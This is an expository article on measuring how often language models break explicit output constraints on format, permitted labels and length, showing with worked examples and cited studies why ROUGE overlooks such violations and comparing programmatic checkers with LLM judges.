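# Measuring instruction violations in language model outputs: format, scope and length rates alongside ROUGE

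## Explicit output constraints and the use of ROUGE to score them

Many instructions given to language models contain explicit output constraints, which are stated rules about an answer's format, the labels it may use, or its length. Researchers have often scored the answers with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, usually written beforehand by a person. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still break the rules, so in 2024 researchers proposed counting the violations directly.

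Suppose an online shop wants to sort its reviews. It gives a model this instruction, followed by a review of some headphones:

> Say how the customer feels about the product, and why. Reply with a JSON object that has the keys "label" and "reason". The label must be positive, negative or mixed. The reason must have at most ten words.

JSON is a notation of braces and quoted names that other programs can read. Suppose the model answers, "Disappointed. The battery died after two days and the shop would not give the customer a refund." This interprets the review correctly, and most people would be happy with it, but the shop's software could not use it. The answer is not a JSON object, "disappointed" is not one of the three labels, and the reason is too long at sixteen words.

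The first sentence of the instruction is the request, which sets the task, and the other three are constraints on the output. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a task t, such as writing a summary, and one or more constraints c that a program can verify. In one of the paper's set-ups, the model first does the task, and the user asks in a later turn for a rewrite that obeys c.

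A task and its output constraint can also conflict. One example from Pyatkin and colleagues asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. They report that many models favour the recipe, while models they trained with rewards for obeying constraints tend to favour the rule. Giving such an answer a single score means choosing how much weight to give each.

The line between restricting the output and explaining the task is not always sharp. The list of labels in the review example restricts the answer, but it also explains part of the task, because it makes "mixed" a possible verdict. The line is clear enough for rules about braces, commas and word counts.

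### What ROUGE computes

ROUGE comes from research on automatic summaries. Even a simple manual check of the summaries at the Document Understanding Conference, a large evaluation sponsored by the US government, would have taken more than 3,000 hours. To reduce this effort, Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a software package that compares a machine's summary with summaries that people wrote.

ROUGE-N works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The evaluator counts the n-grams that the output and the reference have in common and divides:

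recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the output

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone, but later software often returns precision and F-score as well. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*, one function computes all three from the number of matches and the lengths of the two texts.

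ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

recall R = LCS ÷ m

precision P = LCS ÷ n

F = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 the formula gives F1, which simplifies to 2 × LCS ÷ (m + n). At the conference, where ROUGE was first used, the organisers set β so high that only recall counted. This was safe because they also capped the length of the summaries, so a system could not gain matches by writing more. They enforced this cap separately from the ROUGE score.

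Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The first two outputs below are Lin's, and the third has extra words at the end so that its precision and recall differ.

| Output | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| police killed the gunman on Tuesday night | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

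ROUGE-2 gives the first two outputs the same score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores the first output higher because it keeps three of the four words in order ("police … the gunman"), while the second keeps only two.

Lin checked whether ROUGE scores were meaningful by comparing them with human judgments from three years of the conference. The judges had estimated how much of a human summary's content each machine summary covered. That is a sensible test for a summary, but it did not assess format.

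### One score for 1,616 tasks

ROUGE-L spread from summaries to nearly everything else because it gave researchers one score for comparing models across different tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) needed such a score for *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, a collection of 1,616 language tasks, each with a written instruction, covering 76 task types and 55 languages. The answers range from one word to a whole story.

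Other groups at the time tested classification by ranking, in which the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each permitted label and takes the most probable one. Under that procedure a model cannot give an answer outside the list. Wang and colleagues let the model write freely, which they considered a more realistic test, so it could answer "disappointed" even though that was not on the list. They therefore needed a measure that could score any string, as ROUGE-L can. On a one-word label, ROUGE-L behaves much like accuracy, because an exact match scores 1 and a different single word scores 0.

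Across the task types usually treated as classification, the ROUGE-L scores of several models correlated with accuracy at 0.970, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Crowd workers also compared model outputs with references on 60 tasks, with ten instances each. A model earned credit whenever the worker liked its output at least as much as the reference. Across several systems, this human rating correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998.

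Both correlations are strong for the intended purpose of ranking models on a broad mix of tasks. But they are correlations between averages, and a measure can rank systems correctly while scoring many individual answers wrongly. Neither check counted broken constraints separately. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that a model can score well on rewriting and error correction by copying its input.

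One of their baselines shows how hard the average ROUGE-L score is to interpret. It copied the answer from a randomly chosen demonstration and scored 28.5 on the English tasks, close to the 30.2 of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model without instruction training. A copied answer usually has the right form, because it answers another instance of the same task, but its content is right only by luck. The average doesn't show how much of T5's score came from form and how much from content.

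### Training on one task after another

Researchers then began using ROUGE in continual instruction tuning, where the difference between form and content matters a good deal. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks together with their written instructions, so that it learns to follow instructions in general, including new ones. In continual instruction tuning, the model trains on sets of tasks in sequence, because retraining on everything each time takes too much compute. Most of the earlier training data is no longer available at each step. Catastrophic forgetting is a constant risk, in which training on a new task overwrites parameters that older abilities depended on.

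Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CITB*, built the first benchmark for this setting from the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. They tuned a small T5 model on 100 tasks at once, then trained it on a stream of 19 dialogue tasks, one after another, or on a longer stream of 38. During this second stage they tested it on the stream, the initial tasks and 119 unseen tasks. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, citing Wang and colleagues' evidence that it works for both generation and classification.

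That decision went deeper than the choice of a results column, because Zhang and colleagues also defined forgetting in terms of the score. If a(j, i) is the ROUGE-L on task i just after training on task j, and the stream has T tasks, then

backward transfer = the average of a(T, i) − a(i, i) over the first T − 1 tasks

and a negative value means forgetting. Say a task scores 70 right after the model learns it and 55 at the end of the stream. It contributes −15, whether the model lost the ability or merely began to answer in the wrong form. And if the form goes wrong in a way that leaves the shared words alone, the task contributes nothing.

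This is the gap that worried He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Half-listen*. Most of the group worked at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, and part of their data came from in-house tasks such as extracting the names of foods from text. Fourteen of those twenty tasks carried a rule about format or length, and seven demanded JSON. (The paper reached the proceedings of the ACL conference in July 2025 as He, Zhang and colleagues' *Don't Half-listen* (2025), with a partly different list of authors.)

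They call what they saw "half-listening." They trained a model to sort merchants into categories, then tested it on sorting items, a task they had kept out of training. The two instructions are worded similarly but permit different categories. The share of the model's item categories that were not permitted rose from 36.4% before the merchant training to 49.6% after it, as the model carried over categories that belonged to merchants. It had fitted the general wording that the two instructions share and become less sensitive to where the instructions differ.

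He and colleagues use the term "key parts" for stretches of the instruction that guide the content, length and format of the answer. The term covers more than constraints. For a task about who is speaking in a dialogue, their key parts include the request to "identify the speaker" as well as the constraint to respond with "User" or "Agent". In one test, they changed that constraint after training and asked for the two words in lower case. The original model complied in 70% of its answers, and a model trained on all the tasks together never did.

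*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) makes this worry more precise by distinguishing two kinds of forgetting in models that handle images as well as text. In superficial forgetting, the model answers in the wrong form but may still have the knowledge, while in essential forgetting the form is right and the facts are wrong. They argue that an evaluator has to deal with superficial forgetting first because it hides what the model still knows.

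In *SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the baseline model learned a science quiz whose answers are capital letters, then a second task whose answers are mostly in lower case. When it was tested on the quiz again, 70.6% of its semantically correct answers were marked wrong only because it wrote "a" for "A". After a third task, with more capitalised labels, the quiz score rose again, although the model had received no further science training. Accuracy, the measure used here, catches the formatting error but records it as a wrong answer.

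Errors of form can also do more harm than lowering a quiz score. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in stages to translate an operator's requests for a network of edge and cloud computers into controller settings. On the kinds of requests it had learned earlier, the model dropped required clauses and named settings that do not exist. Because both errors change the text only slightly, Li and colleagues scored the outputs by running them in a simulator, after repairing the invalid ones. The model had lost about a quarter of its earlier gain over the default settings.

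*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning under current training practice, in models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. But it measured the loss of earlier knowledge, and a model can keep its knowledge while following format instructions less reliably. He and colleagues also used much harsher training than ordinary instruction tuning, putting a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model through as many as 88 single tasks in a row. The case for worrying about format-following looks strong for long sequences of narrow tasks and weaker elsewhere.

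To tell whether a model has lost knowledge or the ability to follow a format, an evaluator must measure the two separately. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) first establishes one answer format on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then trains the model on school mathematics in another format. It reports how accurately the model follows the MMLU format separately from its accuracy on the questions.

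He and colleagues wanted to cover many kinds of constraint at once. They kept ROUGE as one of several measures of task quality and added three rates, for all of which lower is better. The wrong-format rate is the share of outputs that break a stated rule on delimiters, order, structure or length, among the outputs to which such a rule applies. The out-of-scope rate is the share of answers that fall outside the permitted labels, types or source text, in classification and extraction tasks whose instructions set such limits. The wordy rate is the share of outputs longer than a set threshold.

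## How ROUGE misses a broken constraint

An output can break a stated rule with little or no loss in ROUGE, for several unrelated reasons. An evaluator can remove some of them by changing a setting, but others are inherent to ROUGE because it compares the output only with the reference, not with the instruction.

### Punctuation, capitals and line breaks

A ROUGE program first splits each text into tokens, which for English are roughly its words. By default, OpenMMLab's code lowercases English text, replaces every run of characters other than letters and digits with a space, and splits the result at the spaces.

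Suppose an instruction asks for a plain list and the reference is [1, 2]. The output {[1, 2]} has an extra pair of braces, so a program that expects JSON would reject it. But ROUGE removes punctuation before scoring, which reduces both texts to the tokens 1 and 2. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are therefore all 1.0, the same as for an exact copy.

He and colleagues use a slightly longer list to explain why they did not rely on ROUGE alone. Their reference is also [1, 2], and they compare the outputs {[1, 2, 3]} and [1, 2, 3] under an instruction that requires a one-dimensional list. Both outputs get a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.8, because two of the three output tokens match the two reference tokens. Both are wrong because they contain an extra 3, which accounts for the entire 0.2 loss. The braces in the first output also break the format instruction, but they do not lower its score.

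The online shop that wanted its reviews sorted into JSON has the same problem. Suppose the reference is `{"label": "negative", "reason": "battery died after two days"}` and the model writes `Label: negative. Reason: battery died after two days.` ROUGE reduces both texts to the same eight tokens in the same order, so the output scores 1.0 even though the shop's software cannot read it.

This behaviour is standard. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, which documents another common implementation, describes the same default of replacing non-alphanumeric characters with spaces. Hugging Face, whose version wraps Google's code, warns users that ROUGE ignores case. This makes sense for summaries, since a missing comma has little to do with whether a summary covers the right facts.

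Ignoring case makes less sense when the instruction specifies capitalisation. In one test, He and colleagues changed the required answers from "User" and "Agent" to "user" and "agent". A model trained with DynaInst, which replays old examples during training, capitalised every answer, while a model trained with their own method used lower case in 71% of its answers. ROUGE gives "User" a score of 1.0 against "user", so it could have separated these two models only by how often they named the right speaker.

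Ordinary ROUGE-L also ignores line breaks, according to Google's *ROUGE score*, the page for the package that many others copy. If an instruction asks for three faults, one per line, and the model writes "battery hinge cable" on a single line, the output scores 1.0 against a reference with the same words on three lines. The package's summary-level variant treats each line as a sentence and matches the sentences one by one, but the output still scores 1.0 because its single line contains the word from each line of the reference.

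### Chinese and Japanese text

A pattern that keeps only the letters a to z and digits deletes Chinese and Japanese characters along with punctuation. If an output copies a Chinese reference exactly, both token lists are then empty, and OpenMMLab's functions return 0. In the forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, someone posted a page of zeros, and the explanation given was that the tokenizer removes all non-English characters.

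A page of zeros is easy to notice, and Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) note in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that a score of exactly 0 or 1 over a large dataset often points to a programming error. The problem is harder to notice in text that mixes scripts. For example, the English pattern reduces both the reference 电池用了2天就坏了 ("the battery broke after 2 days") and the output 退款等了2天 ("waited 2 days for the refund") to the single token 2, so the output scores 1.0.

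OpenMMLab's code has a separate tokenizer for Chinese, but unless the evaluator specifies one, the program infers the language from the first output alone. It may therefore tokenize an entire Chinese test set as English if the first output is in English. Anyone repeating the work of He and colleagues needs to check this, because their in-house tasks are in Chinese.

Tokenizers made for other languages restore the words, but not always the delimiters. The package *multilingual rouge* divides Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese text into words and removes only characters that Unicode classes as punctuation, which include brackets, braces and commas. The Chinese tokenizer in LangCheck, a library of evaluation measures, removes commas, colons and slashes after splitting the text. LangCheck's Japanese tokenizer removes commas, full stops, question marks and exclamation marks but not brackets,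 so a stray bracket could lower a Japanese score but a missing comma could not. An evaluator can only find out which delimiters a tokenizer removes by reading the code.

Even with the right tokenizer, the evidence that ROUGE agrees with human readers comes mostly from English. In *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, Forde, Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers have applied ROUGE indiscriminately across languages, and say it is unclear whether its correlation with human judgments in English holds in other languages.

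### Limits and labels

ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference, and many constraints, such as a length limit, don't correspond to any word it could match. For example, a lost-property office might want subject lines of at most three words, with "Lost my keys" as the reference for one message. The output "Lost my keys again" breaks the rule because it has four words. It shares three words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.86. "Missing house keys" obeys the rule and describes the message just as well, but it scores only 0.33 because it shares just the word "keys".

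If the office raises its limit to four words, "Lost my keys again" becomes an acceptable answer, but its ROUGE score stays at 0.86 because neither the answer nor the reference has changed.

Rudd and colleagues recommend scoring each output against several well-written references, which reduces the penalty for rewording. OpenMMLab and Lightning AI let the evaluator keep the best score across references. Adding "Missing house keys" as a second reference would raise the compliant output's score from 0.33 to 1.0 and leave the four-word output's score at 0.86. More references give good answers a fairer score, but ROUGE still doesn't measure whether an output meets the limit.

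ROUGE can also give a wrong but permitted label the same score as an invented one. If the reference in the shop's task is "negative", the permitted label "mixed" and the invented label "disappointed" both score 0. An evaluator would want to treat these errors differently. The shop's software accepts "mixed" and files the review in the wrong place, but it can't file a review labeled "disappointed" at all, even though the model that wrote that label may have understood the review better. If a model replaced one kind of error with the other, its average score would stay the same.

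When labels have more than one word, ROUGE can rank outputs in the wrong order. Suppose a help desk permits three labels, "billing question", "delivery question" and "product fault", and the right answer is "billing question".

| Output | Permitted? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| billing question | yes, and correct | 1.00 |
| billing | no | 0.67 |
| payment question | no | 0.50 |
| delivery question | yes, but wrong | 0.50 |
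| product fault | yes, but wrong | 0.00 |

The truncated label "billing" gets a higher ROUGE score than every wrong label that the software would accept. "Payment question" is an invented label and "delivery question" is a real category, but they get the same score because each shares the word "question" with the reference. The scores depend on the labels' wording, not on whether the labels follow the rule.

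### Extra words

How ROUGE reacts to length depends on which version the evaluator reports. Once an output contains all the reference's words, adding more words doesn't change recall. Rudd and colleagues give the same warning about recall and add that precision has the opposite bias, favouring short summaries even when they leave out relevant details.

F1 lies between precision and recall, and falls a little with every extra word. In the example below, the reference has ten words and the instruction allows at most twelve. Each output contains the whole reference, in order, followed by words that match nothing in it.

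| Words in output | Within the limit? | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | yes | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 13 | no | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 20 | no | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 40 | no | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The eleventh and twelfth words are within the limit and together lower F1 by 0.09, while the thirteenth breaks the limit and lowers F1 by another 0.04. An evaluator could not locate the limit from the F1 scores alone. A cut-off such as 0.9 would not reliably identify answers that are too long, because a short answer in different words would also fall below it.

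### Averages

Published ROUGE figures are usually averages over many tasks, which can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a model answers the 119 unseen tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for their benchmark, and on one task it departs so far from the required form that its score drops from 80 to 20. The average falls by half a point. A gain of about half a point on each of the other 118 tasks would cancel the loss, so the reported average would not change even though the model no longer works for people who need that one task.

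Averaging over outputs, as OpenMMLab's code does, can hide even more, because a small task counts for less than a large one. If the failed task supplied 20 of 10,000 outputs, the same collapse would lower the average by 0.12 points. Both calculations also assume that the failure lowers the task's score, which losing braces or capitals would not do.

An evaluator can easily reduce this part of the problem by reporting each task separately. Hugging Face's version of ROUGE will also return one score per output if the user turns off aggregation. The failed task would then stand out, as long as its form errors had changed some words.

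### How well ROUGE predicted human ratings

Constructed examples show that ROUGE can miss a violation, but not how often this matters. *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this directly. To build their collection, riSum, Skopek and colleagues took 100 documents, including emails, news stories and customer reviews, and used GPT-4 to write three summarization instructions for each. Three other models each answered all 300 instructions. Three people then rated each of the 900 answers, first on whether it followed the instruction, yes or no, and then on how well.

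They then asked which automatic measures could predict the yes-or-no verdict, and rated each measure by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a measure gives a randomly chosen answer that people accepted a higher score than a randomly chosen one that they rejected, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 50% and a perfect measure 100%.

| Measure | AUC | Standard error |
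|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge | 81.7% | 1.7 |
| ROUGE, references by GPT-4 | 79.5% | 1.9 |
| ROUGE, references by the judge's own model | 71.1% | 2.3 |
| Word count | 42.2% | 3.1 |

An LLM judge is a language model that rates the answers. The best one here was a large version of Google's PaLM 2. It rated each answer seven times, and Skopek and colleagues took the mean. "ROUGE" refers to a combination of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and the summary-level ROUGE-L.

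Skopek and colleagues conclude that established metrics such as ROUGE are "not effective" at measuring how well models follow instructions, but this does not fit well with their own results. The best judge and ROUGE with GPT-4 references differ by 2.2 points, about the size of the standard errors. When they ranked the three answers to each instruction, ROUGE with those references came as close to the human order as any method they tried. Their abstract makes a more modest claim, that the new judges perform on par with costly metrics that need high-quality references.

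The harsher verdict on ROUGE is better supported when ROUGE and the judge have the same resources. If an evaluator has nothing better than the large PaLM 2 model, using it to write references for ROUGE gives an AUC of 71.1%, while using it as a judge gives 81.7%. This suggests that ROUGE's performance depended heavily on who wrote the references.

Even the 79.5% may somewhat overstate how well ROUGE performs. Skopek and colleagues point out that models from the same family tend to use similar wording. GPT-3.5, which people rated highest of the three models that answered, is from the same family as GPT-4. Some of ROUGE's success with GPT-4 references could therefore come from wording that GPT-3.5's answers shared with those references.

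The most important figure for explicit output constraints, however, is how many of the 300 instructions contain one, and Skopek and colleagues don't count them. They gave GPT-4 examples such as a summary in three bullet points, in two sentences or in at most 20 words, then encouraged it to write instructions that were specific to the document and "as creative as possible". The three sample instructions they print ask the model to "briefly describe" the purpose of an agreement, to explain some changes and to summarize some final steps. None sets a rule that a program could check without a definition of "briefly".

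The guidelines told raters to consider both the format and the focus of the answer. But a rater gave one verdict for both, so a "no" could mean a missing bullet list or a missed point. If most instructions were about content, then most rejections were also about content, and matching words against a good reference is a sensible way to detect missing content.

The overall AUC of 79.5% is compatible with ROUGE being useless for detecting format errors, or quite good at it. Suppose one in ten of the rejected answers had failed on form alone, and ROUGE did no better than chance on those. An AUC of about 83% on the remaining rejections would be enough to produce 79.5% overall. The sample of rejections was also small, since the raters rejected a little over 100 of the 900 answers by majority vote.

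Skopek and colleagues take the low figure for word count as a sign that length did not sway the raters much. Length limits may still have mattered, because the same 25 words can satisfy one instruction and violate another. Neither a raw word count nor ROUGE takes the limit into account.

### Length and correctness in question answering

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a setting where the effect of length is easier to isolate. Many researchers who build detectors for false answers use ROUGE-L to decide which answers are false, counting an answer as correct if its F1 against the reference is at least 0.3. The paper compares this method with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, on three sets of factual questions, with the models instructed to answer "as briefly as possible".

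The most common mistake it found in the ROUGE labels was rejecting correct but wordy answers. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named the author and gave 1813 as the publication date. Recall is 1.0, but F1 is 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, so the answer counts as false.

The 0.3 threshold acts here as an accidental length limit. Against a one-word reference, a correct answer passes only if it has five words or fewer. An answer that contains a five-word reference in full can have up to 28. The limit depends on the length of the reference and is unrelated to what the instruction allows. For the Mistral model, *The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true.

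The wordy answer did violate the instruction to be brief, but "false" is the wrong label for that violation. An answer of "1815" also fails, so the score can't be used to distinguish a wrong date from an overlong answer.

When the Mistral model was given only a bare instruction, 7.8% of its answers to a set of real search queries passed ROUGE and 39.0% passed the judge. A second prompt added five sample questions with answers of one or two words each. The ROUGE pass rate then rose to 20.9%, while the judge's fell slightly to 35.8%. The near-tripling under ROUGE probably reflects a change in the form of the answers rather than in their accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that part of the gain from such examples comes from better format matching.

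A wrong answer can also pass. A model was asked how many episodes a television season had and answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". The shared word gives an F1 of 0.5, which is high enough to pass.

Three people labelled 200 answers on which ROUGE and the judge had disagreed, a selection described in an appendix to the paper. Agreement with their labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. This is good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two conflict. It doesn't show how often ROUGE is wrong on ordinary answers, so quoting 0.142 as a general figure would be badly misleading.

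ROUGE looks much better over the full question sets. When the prompt contained only the instruction, its AUC against the judge's labels was 0.88 for a Llama model and 0.83 for the Mistral model, higher than any of the four alternatives tested. These included BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. When the prompt also contained sample answers, only one alternative scored higher than ROUGE, and only for Llama.

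### What a different tokenizer or exact match would repair

The evidence supports keeping ROUGE but not using it alone. Some of its weaknesses are also easy to remedy, at least in part.

Most of the libraries accept a custom tokenizer, so an evaluator can count every punctuation mark as a token and preserve capitals. The list [1, 2] then has five tokens and {[1, 2]} has seven, of which five match. F1 drops from 1.0 to 0.83, and "User" no longer matches "user". This may be enough when the reference is only a few tokens long.

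In longer outputs the penalty becomes too small to notice. The shop's JSON reference has 21 tokens under this scheme. An output that lacks only the final brace has 20, and its F1 is 0.98. Most evaluators would consider that a very good score, but a program would reject the output.

Splitting only at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached, causes the opposite error of penalizing valid output. The output {[1, 2]} now shares no token with [1, 2] and scores 0, as one might want. But [1,2] without the space also scores 0, even though any program that reads lists would accept it.

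Exact match, which gives 1 for an identical string and 0 for anything else, is the better choice when only one string is acceptable. It suits a task whose output must end in "user" or "agent", because it counts a capital letter as an error and gives no partial credit for shared wording. It would also stop "billing" from outscoring "delivery question". However, it gives 0 to both a wrong permitted label and an invented one, so the score doesn't show why the answer failed. It is unsuitable for free text, where "Missing house keys" would score 0 along with every other good subject line that differs from the reference.

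Neither remedy helps check a three-word limit, because the number three appears only in the instruction. Someone has to write it into a test.

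## Writing constraints down as checks

Writing such a test requires someone to read the task's instruction and note the rules it states. He and colleagues had people do this for their 148 tasks, 128 in English and 20 in Chinese. Each task's entry has a quality metric, a scope rule and a format rule. The out-of-scope rate measures how often outputs break the scope rules, and the wrong-format rate does the same for the format rules. Either rule can be blank, and both usually are for open-ended tasks such as writing a question about a passage.

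Four student volunteers with a computing background annotated the tasks. They read each task definition with two good and two bad sample answers, then marked any rule about format, length, required words or permitted choices. They also picked the metric that best suited the task, such as accuracy for classification or ROUGE for summaries. He et al. kept a task only if at least three of the four annotators agreed. This removed tasks whose rules people read differently, so the violation rates describe how models handle fairly clear rules.

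### Four entries

| Task | Quality metric | Scope rule | Format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a story a title | ROUGE | none | length of at most 3 |
| List combinations of items | match between unordered sets | none | two-dimensional list |
| Answer a logic question | accuracy | one of the given choices | uppercase letter |
| Extract named entities | F1 | from the text, and of the given types | JSON |

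The title entry gives a number but no unit. The natural unit for an English title is words, while a limit of 7 in one of the Chinese tasks probably means characters. The checker, the program that tests the rule, needs the unit and a way to count hyphenated words, since "A Well-Known Thief" has either three words or four.

For the two-dimensional list, the checker parses the output and confirms that it is a list whose items are all lists of single values. For example, [[1, 2], [1, 3]] passes and [1, 2, 3] fails. The output [[1, 2], [8, 9]] also passes, even if the input had no 8 or 9, because wrong content is left to the quality metric. A JSON parser rejects a list of single-quoted strings such as 'a' and 'b', because JSON requires double quotes. That rejection would be an error in the checker, since the instruction asked for a list, not JSON.

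The logic question has a format rule, which requires a capital letter, and a scope rule, which requires one of the listed choices. If the choices run from A to D, "b" breaks the format rule, "E" breaks the scope rule and "e" breaks both. "D" breaks neither, even when the right answer is B. A scope checker that compares exact strings would also reject "b" and so count one mistake twice. Ignoring case in the scope check avoids this, but the mistake is then counted only if the annotators recorded the capital letter as a separate rule, which they didn't always do. The task with the labels "User" and "Agent" has a scope rule but a blank format rule, so "user" would break no recorded rule under this check.

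For the entity task, suppose the text is "The noodles at Lanzhou House were cold" and the permitted types are dish and shop. The output `{"dish": ["noodles"], "shop": ["Lanzhou House"]}` follows every rule. Changing "noodles" to "beef noodles" breaks the scope rule because that phrase is not in the text, and so does adding a type called "complaint". If the final brace is missing, the output breaks the format rule, and a program that parses the output can't check the entities. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether to count such an output as a scope violation, leave it out of the scope rate, or recover the entities with a more lenient parser. Leaving it out means two models' scope rates may cover different outputs.

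The annotators did not always classify similar rules the same way. A product description must contain a central word, which they recorded as a scope rule, while a question-writing task requires an underscore, which they recorded as a format rule. Both rules require something to appear in the answer, but violations would count toward different rates. Requiring three annotators to agree on each task doesn't prevent this, so anyone copying the scheme should also write down which category each kind of rule belongs to.

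### Which outputs to count

The denominator of a violation rate includes only outputs whose instructions state the rule, so it can be much smaller than the test set. Of the 40 English tasks that He and colleagues held out for testing, only five have a format rule, while more than half have a scope rule. Five of the seven held-out Chinese tasks have a format rule.

Suppose a model breaks the format rule in one of every five outputs that have one. With 100 test items per English task and 500 per Chinese task, the figures are:

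| Held-out tasks | All outputs | Outputs with a format rule | Violations | Violation rate | Violations ÷ all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | 3,500 | 2,500 | 500 | 20% | 14.3% |

The model is equally unreliable in both languages, but dividing by all outputs makes it look almost six times worse in Chinese. Even if it broke every format rule in the English set, its violation rate over all English outputs would be only 12.5%.

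Some rules apply to only some of a task's inputs. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) reprints an instruction that requires at least 500 characters if the user's question is about ancient Chinese classics, and one fixed sentence if it is about any other book. The evaluator should decide whether the length rule applies by reading the question, not the answer. Otherwise, if a model wrongly gives the fixed sentence in response to a question about *Journey to the West*, that response would be left out of the denominator instead of counted as a violation.

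The evaluator must also decide how to count empty outputs, because an empty output fails a rule that demands JSON but satisfies any upper limit on length. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are empty and 18 of the other 90 are not valid JSON. The violation rate is 20% if the evaluator drops the empty outputs and 28% if they count as violations. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of instruction following in conversations, counts them as failures. Of the 249 empty answers to its format tasks, 246 came from proprietary models, so dropping them would have favoured those models.

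Finally, an instruction can contain rules that no output could satisfy together. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to twenty instructions in one prompt and found that 15 of the 231 possible pairs were logically impossible, such as valid JSON together with a Markdown heading. Any output would violate such a pair, so the violation is not evidence about the model. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a task only if a strong model satisfies every constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

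### Choosing between a program and an LLM judge

A program can check any rule that comes down to counting, parsing or looking something up in a list. Most of the rules He and colleagues recorded are of this kind. Checking rules about tone, topic or audience requires interpreting the text, and evaluators often use an LLM judge for this. Anand and Chattaraj avoided using judges in their benchmark by dropping two of their 24 instructions, one asking for exactly one analogy and the other for a counterargument.

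In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that giving every rule to a judge, though simpler, can produce very inaccurate results. They built a set of 820 outputs for English writing tasks, of which 429 (52.3%) broke at least one constraint, and tested several ways of using GPT-4.1 to find the violations. The last column below, calculated from their error counts, gives the violation rate each method would have reported.

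| Method | Violating outputs accepted (of 429) | Compliant outputs rejected (of 391) | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with two examples | 347 | 2 | 10.2% |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 | 68.4% |
| Judge on each constraint separately | 81 | 49 | 48.4% |
| Programs and a judge combined | 23 | 18 | 51.7% |

The same model would have produced a rate of 10% or 68% on the same outputs, depending on the prompt. Judging each constraint separately gives a rate within four points of the true one, but partly because its 130 wrong verdicts offset one another.

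The combined method, which gives the paper its name, joins logic and language models. A model first splits the instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula for how they relate, for instance that meeting either of two conditions is enough. It then sorts the constraints into "logic" ones, for which it writes a Python checker, and "semantic" ones, for which it writes a question to a judge. A solver puts the verdicts into the formula and returns the result. Programs help with word limits, for example, because they count the words, while Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number.

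Most of the remaining errors came from the model's part in the process. In all 23 cases where the system accepted a violation, GPT-4.1 had altered the output while passing it to the checker, and the altered version obeyed the instruction. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the system did worse than a plain judge. It put constraints in the wrong group for 508 of the 820 instructions, and sometimes tested an essay's topic by searching for a word such as "education". An evaluator with a fixed list of tasks can avoid both problems by sorting the rules by hand and having the program read the saved output directly.

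This test probably makes current judges look weaker than they are, because a program can check eight of its ten constraint types and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, usually uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and takes the majority of three verdicts. The three verdicts differed in 5 of 100 sampled instruction checks, and comparison with human labels found no errors in the sampled instruction verdicts.

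Judges are also unstable. When Zhou and Shbita ran the same judge on the same outputs with different random seeds, scores varied by up to 2%. Scores moved by 2–4% between the English and Chinese versions of a benchmark, though the language could affect the model under test as much as the judge. Zhou and Shbita recommend programs for properties that a rule can decide, and judges only for specific, narrow criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that a majority vote over repeated verdicts makes judges more reliable, though each extra vote helps less.

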